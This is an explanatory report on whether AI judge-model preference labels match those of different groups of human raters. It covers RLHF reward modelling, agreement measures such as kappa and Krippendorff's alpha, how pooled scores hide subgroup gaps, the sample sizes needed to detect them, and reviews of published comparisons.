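# Agreement between AI and human preference labels across groups of raters

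## AI preference labels and how agreement with people is measured

A preference label records which of two or more AI answers to the same prompt a rater judged best. Companies that build chatbots collect tens of thousands of these labels to train models and compare them. At first people supplied all the labels, but since 2022 developers have given a growing share of the work to language models like those that write the answers, because models label faster and at a small fraction of the cost. Researchers usually justify the switch by showing that a model's labels match human labels about as often as people's labels match each other. But people disagree about what makes a good answer, and a single agreement figure for all raters does not show whose judgments the model reproduces.

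### How a label shapes a chatbot

Suppose a user writes that her widowed father wants her to move home and look after him, and asks whether she should. Answer A advises her to put her own work and life first and explains how to arrange paid care. Answer B treats her father's wish as a serious claim on her and suggests ways to make the move bearable. Neither answer contains a mistake. A rater (a person who supplies labels) reads both and picks one. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative shown, rather than correct in any global sense.

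The method that turns such choices into a chatbot's habits is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, describe it in three phases. Developers first take a language model that has learned to continue text and fine-tune it on good examples of the task. They then sample pairs of answers, have raters label them, and train a reward model on the labels. A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score. Training adjusts it to make this quantity small, on average over all the labelled pairs:

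$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer the rater preferred, $y_l$ the other answer and $r$ the reward model's score. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.31 if the preferred answer scores one point above the other. If it scores one point below, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores toward the opposite order.

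In the last phase, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers often add a penalty for differing too much from the starting model. Without it, the chatbot can start producing unnatural text that scores highly but that people would not want to read.

In this last phase, the reward model's score replaces the raters' judgments, even on prompts that no rater saw, so it matters a good deal who the raters were. If six in ten raters choose answer B, the loss is lowest when B scores about 0.4 points above A, because $\sigma(0.4)$ is roughly 0.6. If six in ten raters in a different workforce choose A, the loss is lowest when A scores about 0.4 points above B, and training pushes the chatbot's advice about ageing fathers in the opposite direction for every user. According to Lambert, professional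 workforces now produce the datasets behind the most popular models, which raises the question of who these workers are and how their workplace affects their choices. They may not resemble the people who use the chatbot.

### When a model supplies the labels

AI feedback consists of preference labels or scores produced by a judge model, which is a language model prompted to rate or compare texts. Developers use these labels or scores in place of human ones to train or evaluate another model, and the rest of the pipeline can stay the same.

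Lee and colleagues gave their judge model a prompt containing instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, the text with its two candidate answers, and a closing phrase asking for a verdict. They took the probabilities the model assigned to "1" and "2" as its next output and rescaled them to add up to one, which gave a graded label such as 0.6 for the first answer and 0.4 for the second. Because the order of the answers can sway a judge model, they ran every comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time, and averaged the results. Their smallest model chose the same position both times on 56% of pairs, and even the largest did so on 18%. They also tried training the chatbot without a reward model, using the judge model to score each new answer from 1 to 10 during training.

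Another variant gives the judge model written principles along with the two answers. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, the judge model selects the answer that is better and fits the principles more closely. Lambert describes Constitutional AI as the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data in RLHF.

Lambert calls AI feedback "a default method" in the research literature and puts the 2026 price of one human preference label at a dollar or more, against less than a cent for a model's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists both human and AI feedback among the training techniques, and adds that workers from data platforms help with preference selection and safety evaluation. Judge models also do much of the testing. When Anthropic (2026) checked whether Claude Sonnet 5.5 treats political views even-handedly, another Claude model graded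 its answers to 1,350 pairs of opposed requests. AI companies still guard human labels as a competitive advantage, and the exact mix of human and AI feedback behind the latest models is unknown outside the companies.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI preference data has little noise but a lot of bias. Careless mistakes by many raters go in different directions, so they tend to cancel out. A judge model's bias recurs across all its labels, and a system trained on them can learn it. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) represents the difference between human and AI preferences with two probabilities. For any prompt and pair of answers, people prefer the first answer with probability $g$, and the judge model prefers it with probability $\tilde{g}$, which may not equal $g$. This notation uses a single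 $g$ for all people. If groups of people differ, there are several values of $g$, and $\tilde{g}$ may be closer to some than to others.

### Choices, ratings and safety verdicts

A preference label records which of two answers a rater prefers. Raters may indicate how strongly they prefer one, for instance on a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly reduce this rating to a choice of A or B before they train the reward model.

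Much of the evidence about differences between groups of raters comes from labels other than preferences. These include scores for how offensive or polite a single text is, for example from 1 to 5, and judgments of whether a chatbot's reply is unsafe.

Ratings are only indirect evidence of preferences. If one group rates two comments 2 and 4 for offensiveness and another rates them 3 and 5, the groups disagree on both ratings, but both find the second comment more offensive and would make the same choice between the two. Two groups can also agree exactly on how polite two answers are and still prefer different ones, because politeness is only one of the things people weigh. The rated texts may also be emails or comments written by people, whereas a reward model has to score a chatbot's answers.

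Safety verdicts are closer to preference labels than offensiveness ratings are, since they concern chatbot replies, but they are coarse. Lee and colleagues had people judge the harmlessness of each reply separately because many replies were equally safe and so hard to rank. Two replies that everyone calls safe can still differ in ways that a user cares about. So if a judge model's safety verdicts or offensiveness ratings are closer to one group's, that gives only some reason to suspect that its preferences are too.

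### Four measures of agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two sources give the same label:

$$P = \frac{\text{items with the same label}}{\text{all items}}$$

If a judge model and a rater compare 100 pairs of answers and choose the same answer in 75, agreement is 75%. Lee and colleagues call this measure "AI labeler alignment". They first round each graded label to a choice of one answer, so a narrow 0.6 counts the same as a near-certain 0.99.

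Percent agreement can be high by luck. Suppose a rater marks 10 of 100 chatbot replies as unsafe, and a judge model also marks 10, but only 5 of them are the same replies. The two agree on those 5 and on the 85 that both call safe, which makes 90%. A useless judge that called everything safe would also reach 90%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement to expect if each source kept its overall rate of "safe" and "unsafe" but handed out the labels at random. In the example $p_e$ is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. The judge that calls everything safe gets a kappa of 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. For choices between two answers shown in random order, each side tends to win about half the time, so chance agreement is near 50% and the 75% above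 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.5.

Cohen's kappa compares two sources. Large datasets usually have many raters, each of whom labels only some of the items, and for these researchers often turn to Krippendorff's alpha. As Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, note, it copes with several raters, with missing labels, and with both categories and ordered scales. It compares disagreement within items to the disagreement that chance would produce:

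$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Take four replies with eleven safety verdicts between them:

| Reply | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | safe | safe | safe |
| 2 | safe | safe | unsafe |
| 3 | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| 4 | safe | safe | (none) |

The raters disagree only on reply 2, where two of the three possible pairs of verdicts differ. The observed disagreement $D_o$ is the average share of differing pairs across the replies, weighted by each reply's number of verdicts, which gives (3 × 2/3) / 11 = 0.18. The expected disagreement $D_e$ is the chance that two verdicts drawn from all eleven, seven "safe" and four "unsafe", differ, which is 56/110, or 0.51. Alpha is then 1 − 0.18/0.51, or about 0.64. On an ordered scale, the calculation also gives more weight to a gap between 1 and 5 than to a gap between 1 and 2.

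For numerical ratings, researchers often average the scores that raters gave each text and correlate the averages with the model's scores:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (m_i - \bar{m})(h_i - \bar{h})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i - \bar{m})^2 \, \sum_i (h_i - \bar{h})^2}}$$

Here $m_i$ is the model's score for text $i$, $h_i$ is the average human score for that text, and the bars mark means over all the texts. If the human averages for four texts are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the model gives 2, 1, 4 and 5, the correlation is 0.85. If the model gives 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1, even though every score is one point too high. Correlation measures whether the scores rise and fall together, so a constant shift doesn't change it. This matters when one group finds everything a little more offensive than another group does.

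A researcher can compute any of these measures over all raters' labels, which gives pooled agreement, or over one group's labels, which gives subgroup agreement.

### The human ceiling

An agreement score between a model and people should be compared with the human ceiling, which is how well people agree with each other, or with themselves when they label the same item again. Omar and colleagues explain that this matters when a model is scored against the majority vote, as is common, because individual raters also depart from the majority, so even a person would fall short of a perfect score by an amount that depends on the task. They computed alpha among human raters for a range of datasets. It was 0.88 for naming the object in a photograph and 0.72 for spotting abuse in conversations with AI systems. It was 0.28 for MultiPref, a set of human choices between AI answers, and 0.20 for DICES-350,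 a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety. An alpha of 0.3 between a model and people would therefore be far below the human ceiling on the photographs but close to it on MultiPref.

A model's agreement with people should be compared with how often people agree with each other on similar items. For the summaries in their study, Lee and colleagues compared their model's 78% agreement with an earlier estimate that people agree on 73–77% of such comparisons. But they had kept only the comparisons on which the human rater felt confident, and people probably agree more often on those.

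The term "ceiling" is also imprecise. If seven of ten raters prefer answer A to answer B, a judge model that chooses A matches the majority vote perfectly. It matches the individual raters 70% of the time, which is the most any single label could achieve. Two raters picked at random from the ten agree less often, in 24 of the 45 possible pairs, or 53%. A model that always chooses the majority's answer will therefore agree with raters more often than they agree with each other, so it can be called "as good as a human rater" even though it never matches the raters in the minority.

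Omar and colleagues argue that training and evaluation usually need one target per item, so the signal that raters share matters most. They therefore test whether a model can replace a human rater by drawing three human labels for each item, replacing one at random with the model's label, and comparing agreement (alpha) before and after. The model passes if, allowing for sampling error, the replacement lowers alpha by no more than a tenth of the human disagreement, $1 - \alpha$. On MultiPref that margin is about 0.07, so alpha has to stay above roughly 0.21. They advise against using the test where human alpha is below 0.2, because in their simulations even random labels began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1. They also warn that a model can pass even if it disagrees with a smaller group of raters, because the replaced label can come from anyone in the pool.

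## What a pooled agreement score can and cannot hide

Pooled percent agreement is a weighted average. If group $g$ supplied a share $w_g$ of all the labels, and the judge model agrees with a share $P_g$ of that group's labels, then

$$P = \sum_g w_g P_g$$

Suppose one group supplied 80% of the labels and the judge agrees with 82% of them. A second group supplied the other 20%, and the judge agrees with 62% of those. Pooled agreement is 0.8 × 82% + 0.2 × 62% = 78%. A judge that agreed with each group 78% of the time would get the same score. With these group sizes, a pooled score of 78% is compatible with any agreement rate for the smaller group, from 0% (if the larger group's rate is 97.5%) to 100% (if the larger group's rate is 72.5%).

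The weights depend on who did the labelling, which may have little to do with who uses the chatbot. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) compared five datasets of offensive and hateful language. Black raters' share was about a third in one dataset and between 4% and 13% in the other four. If a group supplies 4% of the labels and its agreement is 20 points lower than everyone else's, the pooled score drops by 0.8 points, which is less than the standard error of a score computed from 1,000 labels.

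A judge's correlation with the average of two groups' ratings can be higher than its correlation with either group's ratings. Suppose the judge's scores correlate 0.5 with each group's ratings, and the two groups' ratings are equally spread out but uncorrelated with each other. The judge then correlates 0.71 with the average of the two, so the pooled score overstates how well the judge matches either group.

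Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found two real panels whose ratings were almost unrelated. In SummEval, a public dataset of 1,600 machine-written news summaries, three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on qualities such as coherence and relevance. A judge model's scores correlated 0.55 with the experts' average and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so they were not answering at random. The experts' average predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did. Merging the panels with equal weight and equal spread would give the judge a correlation of about 0.41, which describes its agreement with neither panel. The experts had revised their scores after seeing each other's, so the difference between the panels may come from the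 rating procedure as well as from the raters.

### The most that two groups can differ

When a judge chooses between two answers, its rates of agreement with two groups' majorities can differ by at most the share of items on which those majorities chose different answers. Only those items can contribute to the gap, because the judge must match exactly one majority on each. On every other item, it matches both or neither.

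Let $d$ be the share of items that are disputed, and $p$ the share of those on which the judge matches the first group. Disputed items add $dp$ to the judge's agreement with the first group's majority and $d(1-p)$ to its agreement with the second's, so

$$\text{gap} = dp - d(1-p) = d(2p-1)$$

Suppose the majorities of two groups disagree on a quarter of the items, and the judge matches the first group on 90% of those and the second on the other 10%. Its overall agreement with the first group is then 0.25 × 0.8, or 20 points, higher than with the second. If it also matches the shared majority on 85% of the undisputed items, it agrees with the first group's majority on 86% of all items and with the second's on 66%.

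The gap cannot exceed $d$, so groups that disagree on 5% of items can be at most 5 points apart, even if the judge matches the same group every time. With $d$ = 0.05 and $p$ = 0.9, the gap is 4 points, although the judge picks the first group's answer in nine disputes out of ten. A small gap can therefore come from a judge that matches both groups about equally often in disputes, or from groups that rarely disagree, and readers can tell which only if researchers report $d$ and $p$ separately.

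This limit applies to majority preferences. If 90% of one group and 60% of another prefer answer A, the two majorities agree, so the item is not disputed. But a judge that chooses A agrees with 90% of the first group's labels and only 60% of the second's.

### A gap without any bias

Differences of that kind can produce a gap even when the judge follows both groups equally well. Suppose a judge matches each group's majority on 80% of items. Members of the first group side with their own majority 90% of the time, and members of the second do so 70% of the time. The judge agrees with a member when both match the majority or both depart from it:

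$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 74\%$$

$$0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 62\%$$

The calculation assumes that, within each group, the judge is equally likely to match the majority whether members are united or split. In practice, the judge probably matches the majority more often when members are united, which would raise the agreement figures. But the 12-point gap here comes entirely from differences in how consistent each group's members are with each other.

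Comparing each figure to the human ceiling does not solve the problem. Under the same assumptions, two members of the first group agree with each other 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and two members of the second agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The judge's agreement with raters is therefore 8 points below human agreement in the first group and 4 points above it in the second, although the judge matches both majorities equally often.

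Scoring the judge against each group's majority would remove the artefact, but only with enough raters to identify that majority. With three raters per group on each item, the observed majority in the less consistent group often differs from the group's true majority. The judge then agrees with the observed majority on 78% of items in the more consistent group and 67% in the less consistent one. With eleven raters per group, the figures are 80% and 75%.

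Alipour and colleagues found signs of this effect in about 219,000 labels. They had GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash rate texts that people had also rated, then fitted a regression to predict when a model and a rater would give the same label. The dataset and the rater's gender and ethnicity explained very little, with a pseudo-R² of 0.015, where 0 means no predictive value. Pseudo-R² rose to 0.213 when they added the label itself, the difficulty of the text, the rater's readiness to take offence, and how close the rater's label was to the average for their gender and ethnicity. Models more often matched raters who were close to their group's average. After these adjustments, the models still matched Black raters less often than White raters, so differences in consistency do not seem to fully explain that gap.

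### What a majority vote removes

Many datasets contain a single label per item, usually the majority's choice. Suppose five raters, four from one group and one from another, compare each pair of answers, and members of each group always agree with each other. The majority label is then always the larger group's choice. A judge that reproduces these labels perfectly scores 100%, even though it never matches the smaller group when the groups disagree. Taking the majority vote discards the smaller group's dissenting labels, so no later measure of agreement with the majority label can detect the disagreement.

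*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) measured how well majority labels represent individual raters. In one dataset, 1,481 people had judged whether short texts were positive or negative. Cohen's kappa between a rater's own labels and the majority labels averaged 0.42 for White raters and 0.37 for Black raters. That difference is statistically significant but small compared to the standard deviation within each group, which was about 0.26. Differences by gender and politics were not significant. About a third of all raters had very low agreement with the majority. A less consistent group would also score lower, so the lower average for Black raters does not show that they shared a view that was lost in the majority vote.

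*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) provides better evidence of shared minority views. It fitted simple rules to different groups' safety verdicts and, for most demographic groups, found rules that picked out items the group had called unsafe but the majority had called safe. A model trained on the majority labels would not learn that those groups consider the items harmful.

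Averaging ratings can also hide how much the raters within a group disagree. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives an example in which four men rated a comment 2, 2, 3 and 3 for offensiveness and four women rated it 1, 1, 3 and 5, so both groups average 2.5.

### How uncertain human labels flatter a machine

Majority labels also distort the comparison with the human ceiling. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, had Claude 3 Sonnet label sentence pairs from MNLI, a dataset in which raters decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Five people had labelled each pair. Over the whole dataset, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.70 among people and 0.72 between the model's most frequent label and the human majority, so the model seemed slightly better than a person. The researchers then divided the pairs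 by how many people agreed:

| Human labels | Share of pairs | Alpha among people | Alpha between model and human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The model's apparent advantage comes from the pairs that people disagreed about. It is well behind on the pairs they agreed about, where the right label seems clearest.

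A simulation in the same study shows that random labelling can produce such an advantage. Elangovan and colleagues generated two artificial human labels for each item and added a third label at random. When the two human labels differ, the random one may match one of them, so its agreement on those items cannot be lower than theirs. With enough such items, the random labeller seemed to agree with the human labels better than they agreed with each other.

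Elangovan and colleagues found a similar pattern in preference labels, though in very small samples. When people and GPT-4 compared answers from two older chatbots, Claude v1 and GPT-3.5, alpha was 0.40 among people and 0.54 between GPT-4 and the human majority. People were unanimous on 14 comparisons, and GPT-4 made the same choice in only 57% of them. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by level of human agreement, using several measures, and plotting the labels. They also propose a measure that compares the spread of human and machine labels, so the judge does not have to match a single "correct" label.

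Dividing items into unanimous and contested ones guarantees that human agreement will be perfect on the first group and poor on the second. Comparing the judge to a majority or median of several people also gives it an advantage, since that is steadier than one person's label. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) therefore held out each human rater in turn and compared that person to the median of the others, much as a study compares a judge to the median of everyone.

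He and colleagues studied ratings of code and of text about code. In one test, six people rated how well 400 short messages explained the reason for a software change. On the half with the widest disagreement, GPT-4's alpha with the human median was 0.63, while alpha among people was 0.40. But held-out people reached 0.57, and the difference between their score and GPT-4's was not statistically significant. In another test, a human rater took the judge's place and, on contested items, appeared to beat the others by at least as much as GPT-4-turbo did. Across all items, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored significantly below the held-out people on every criterion tested.

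Neither study separates raters into groups, and overall disagreement cannot show whether groups differ. A 3–2 split may mean that all five raters found the choice hard, or that three raters from one group clearly preferred one option and two from another group clearly preferred the other. The judge's choice favours one group only in the second case.

### How many labels a comparison needs

Even with the right data, small gaps are hard to detect. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of test questions needed to compare two models. For two groups of raters with independent labels and agreement near $P$, it becomes

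$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2 \times 2P(1-P)}{\delta^2}$$

$n$ is the number of labels per group and $\delta$ is the gap to detect. The two $z$ values are 1.96 for a 5% risk of a false alarm and 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. At 75% agreement, detecting a 3-point gap requires 7.85 × 0.375 / 0.0009, or roughly 3,300 labels per group. A 10-point gap requires about 300, and a 1-point gap about 29,000.

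Detecting a gap between groups takes more labels in total when the groups supply unequal numbers of them. A 3-point gap takes about 6,500 labels with equal groups, but about 10,200 if one group supplies a fifth of the labels.

These figures assume that every label is independent, which is rarely true. A rater who differs from the judge on one pair is likely to differ on others, so 50 labels from one person contain less information than one label from each of 50 people. *GYROval* (2026) gives a standard correction from survey statistics, due to Kish, which multiplies the required number by

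$$1 + \rho(m - 1)$$

where $m$ is the average number of labels per rater and $\rho$ measures how alike one rater's labels are, in this case in whether they match the judge. If $\rho$ is 0.05 and each rater supplies 50 labels, the multiplier is 3.45. Each group then needs about 11,300 labels from 226 people. With 10 labels per rater it needs only about 4,700 labels, but from 474 people. However many labels each person supplies, fewer than about 160 people per group will not be enough.

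The number of raters matters as well as the number of labels, as *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) found for ratings of summaries. By one measure of error, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the best number of raters per item for the DICES safety data was 40 when the analysis ignored each person's habits across items and 100 when it took them into account. DICES-350 has 112 raters in ten groups by race and gender, which *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) found too few to tell whether GPT-4 agreed more with some groups than others.

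Labels can also cluster by item, such as when many pairs of answers respond to similar prompts. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this clustering tripled the standard error. A study would need nine times as many labels to make up for a threefold increase. If both groups label the same items, part of the variation between items cancels out, which can offset some of the increase.

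### What a reader would need to check

To check subgroup agreement, a reader needs the judge's label for every item and each rater's label, along with the rater's anonymous code and group memberships. The reader can then compute $w_g$, $P_g$, $d$ and $p$, as well as how consistent each group is and how strongly labels cluster by rater. The reader can also run Omar and colleagues' replacement test separately within each group.

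Most releases contain less. Prabhakaran and colleagues distinguish four levels of detail: the majority label alone, the share of votes for each label, every rater's individual labels, and those labels with information about the raters' backgrounds. Only the last allows a reader to compare groups, and they recommend publishing it where researchers can do so responsibly. If the background details could identify people, a table of each group's votes on every item, next to the judge's choice, would still let readers calculate $d$ and $p$, though not correct for clustering by rater.

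Prabhakaran and colleagues also ask researchers to document how they recruited and selected raters and how they assigned items to them. Without this documentation, a reader cannot tell whether one group received harder items.

Filtering can also remove the evidence. Narayanan examined 13 datasets that researchers use to validate judges and found that only SummEval allowed a full comparison of two panels on individual items. Some of the requirements were specific to that comparison. DICES, for example, failed only because a single chatbot had written all its replies, which would not prevent a check of subgroup agreement. But HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two public datasets of human judgments about AI answers, include only the three most similar labels out of up to five per item. For a choice between two answers, that rule would turn a 3–2 split into a unanimous vote.

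## Comparisons of AI and human labels that pool all raters

The claim that AI labels can replace human ones rests largely on two studies from 2023 and 2024, one about training chatbots and one about ranking them. Researchers still cite the scores, but they are outdated because the judge models tested are now several generations old. Neither study reports agreement for any subgroup of raters.

### Labels for summaries and chatbot replies

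For the study of training, Lee and colleagues reused human labels from two public collections. Raters chose between two summaries of a Reddit post for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), and crowdworkers chose between two chatbot replies for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Lee and colleagues drew 3,000 to 4,000 pairs for each of three tasks (summaries, helpful replies and harmless replies) and counted how often PaLM 2 Large, a Google model, matched the single human label on each pair.

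The researchers tried about ten prompts per task. Some just asked which answer was better, while others resembled the detailed instructions that human raters receive. In some versions, the model first wrote out its reasons, then gave a verdict in response to a second prompt that included them. The best prompt beat the plainest by less than three points on every task. Model size mattered more. On summaries, the smallest version of PaLM 2 agreed with people 62.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the largest.

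Lee and colleagues then trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, and used each to train a chatbot. People compared the results with the starting model:

| | Summaries | Helpful replies | Harmless replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model's agreement with human labels (best prompt) | 78.0% | 69.1% | 72.1% |
| Accuracy of reward model trained on human labels | 79.3% | 76.0% | 72.1% |
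| Accuracy of reward model trained on AI labels | 74.2% | 67.8% | 69.7% |
| Result for chatbot trained with human labels | preferred 73% of the time | preferred 64% of the time | 76% of replies harmless |
| Result for chatbot trained with AI labels | preferred 71% of the time | preferred 63% of the time | 88% of replies harmless |

Accuracy here is the share of held-out human preferences that the reward model predicted. For harmlessness, the starting model scored 64%.

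The human ceilings for these datasets depend on the researchers who ran the projects. For the summary labels, the 73% estimate is how often hired raters agreed with researchers. Researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, and on about 95% when they had discussed the comparisons together. Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with its researchers only about 63% of the time, so the two groups were clearly not interchangeable. PaLM 2 agreed with the crowdworkers more often than that, but the two figures come from different sets of pairs, so they do not prove that the model matched the crowdworkers' preferences better than the researchers did.

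### Equal win rates without equal labels

When people compared a chatbot trained on AI labels with one trained on human labels, they chose the one trained on AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful replies. Neither figure differs significantly from an even split. This is good evidence that AI labels can train a chatbot that people like about as much as one trained on human labels, but it does not show that the two sets of labels agree.

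On helpfulness, the reward model trained on AI labels was eight percentage points less accurate at predicting held-out human preferences than the one trained on human labels, but the resulting chatbots were equally popular. Lee and colleagues also trained two reward models for summaries, using AI labels from different prompts. The one that predicted human preferences more accurately (77.9% versus 74.2%) produced the less popular language model.

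Chatbots learn patterns that recur across thousands of training labels. If AI and human labels both tend to favour fuller summaries, chatbots trained on either set will learn to write them, even if the labels conflict on many pairs. Length accounted for part of the trained chatbots' improvement. Their summaries averaged 164 and 161 characters, against 132 from the starting model. After Lee and colleagues adjusted for length, the win rates over the starting model fell from 71% and 73% to 59% and 61%.

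The harmlessness result supports the same conclusion. The AI labels differed from the crowdworkers' labels in more than a quarter of cases, yet people judged the chatbot trained on the AI labels more harmless than the one trained on the crowdworkers' labels. The crowdworkers may have labelled carelessly, or the people who judged the chatbots may have had different standards. Lee and colleagues do not describe those people, so a reader cannot tell which explanation is right.

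An even split can also hide opposite preferences. If half the evaluators choose the chatbot trained on AI labels 70% of the time and the other half choose it 30% of the time, its overall win rate is 50%.

### GPT-4 compared with students and website visitors

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) compared judge models with two sets of human raters in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. The first set was 58 people who compared six chatbots' answers to MT-bench, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups. The second was visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. The researchers sampled 3,000 of these votes.

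GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the order of the answers reversed. If its choice changed, the researchers recorded a tie. They calculated agreement with and without ties:

| | MT-bench, first question | MT-bench, follow-up | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person, with ties | 66% | 66% | 64% |
| Two people, with ties | 63% | 67% | not measured |
| GPT-4 and a person, without ties | 85% | 85% | 87% |
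| Two people, without ties | 81% | 82% | not measured |

The often-repeated result that GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80% of the time, as often as they agree with each other, excludes ties. Excluding ties reduced the number of first-question comparisons between GPT-4 and a person from 1,343 to 859. In the excluded third, the person or GPT-4 had no clear preference, and many of these comparisons were probably close calls.

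Many of the remaining comparisons were easy because the six chatbots ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, a model with no training in conversation. GPT-4's labels matched people's about 70% of the time when two chatbots were similarly good, and nearly 100% of the time when one was far better. The lower figure is more relevant to a developer choosing between two versions of a current model, since most of those comparisons are close.

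The results also include a possible example of a judge model that has a consistent bias despite high average agreement with people. Claude v1 agreed with people on 85% of first-question comparisons without ties, the same as GPT-4, but it gave its own answers a win rate 25% higher than people did. Zheng and colleagues caution that they had too little data to establish that judge models favour their own answers.

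Some disagreements between raters and GPT-4 were matters of opinion. When a rater's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the rater GPT-4's explanation. Raters called the explanation reasonable in 75% of these cases but wanted to change their choice in only 34%, so in about four cases out of ten they accepted GPT-4's reasoning and still preferred the other answer.

### Who the raters were

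Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, tested much newer judge models on where to place advertisements in chatbot answers. They say more about their raters than the earlier studies do, but their main results still pool everyone:

| Comparison | Raters | Human labels per item | Background reported | Agreement by subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, labels | raters from two earlier projects | one | none | none |
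| Lee and colleagues, finished chatbots | not described | three | none | none |
| Zheng and colleagues, MT-bench | 58 people, mostly graduate students from more than ten universities | about 1.6 | occupation | none |
| Zheng and colleagues, Chatbot Arena | visitors from 2,114 internet addresses | one | none | none |
| Ai and colleagues | students and researchers at universities in the US, Canada and China | one | occupation, country of university, English proficiency | none in the main results |

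The number of raters in the advertising study is unclear. Ai and colleagues describe recruiting 12 people, but their summary of individual raters lists 32 for one half of the experiment and 30 for the other.

With one label per item, a reader cannot work out how often two groups would have disagreed on the same pair, or tell a rater's settled preference from a slip. The MT-bench figure of 1.6 is an average, and more than half of the first-question pairs with any human vote had only one.

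*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a demographic survey that its raters received together with a job satisfaction survey. Nineteen people answered the satisfaction survey. Researchers can describe a workforce of roughly that size, but it is too small to compare raters by race, age or education.

### Pairs on which people split

MultiPref has four human labels for each of its roughly 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers, and alpha among the human raters was only 0.28. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that raters disagreed about which answer was better on about 39% of pairs, not counting those where every rater was indifferent or had only a slight preference. On 11% of all pairs, one rater considered the first answer significantly better and another the second.

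Zhang and colleagues read samples of these pairs to find out why people disagreed. In MultiPref, answer length contributed to 38% of the disagreements, formatting to 20% and an ambiguous request to another 20%. Errors and faulty output contributed to only 14%. In one example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer has 356 words and the other has 53, and a rater could reasonably prefer either.

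Zhang and colleagues also found that judge models consistently pick a winner on pairs that divide raters. This can penalize a chatbot for asking what an unclear request means, or for refusing a request that only some people find unsafe. Reward models also scored the two answers about as far apart on these pairs as on pairs with strong agreement, even when trained on every rater's label instead of the majority's.

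Splits like these don't necessarily follow group lines, but they are common enough that groups could differ. Suppose the majorities of two groups preferred different answers on one in four of the pairs that divided MultiPref's raters, or about 10% of all pairs. A judge that agreed with the first group's majority on 80% of those pairs would, across all pairs, agree with it 6 percentage points more often than with the second group's.

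A 6-point gap between groups could easily go unnoticed in MT-bench. By Miller's formula, detecting it at 85% agreement takes at least about 560 labels per group. MT-bench had 859 first-question votes without ties in total, and each rater judged at least 20 questions, so the votes were not independent. Because the pooled score is a weighted average, a much larger gap could also go unnoticed if one group supplied few of the votes.

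### Eight judges and one shared lean

This concern still applies to newer judge models. Ai and colleagues took 258 conversations and inserted the same advertisement before, early in, late in or after each answer. Raters compared two versions at a time on six questions, including which they preferred overall, and could choose a tie. The study covered advertisements with and without a "Sponsored" label.

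Eight judge models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered the same questions. Their majority vote matched the human label 47.9% of the time for labelled advertisements and 50.4% for unlabelled ones. Random guessing among the three options would match it 33% of the time. The best single judge did about as well as the vote, at 48.1% and 50.3%.

Combining AI judges helps if they make different mistakes, but these judges shared a bias. When comparing unlabelled advertisements, people most often preferred the one placed late in the answer, while seven of the eight judges most often preferred the one placed after the answer. The judges agreed with each other on 65% of labelled comparisons and 63% of unlabelled ones, well above their agreement with people. Agreement among several AI judges is therefore weak evidence that people would agree with them.

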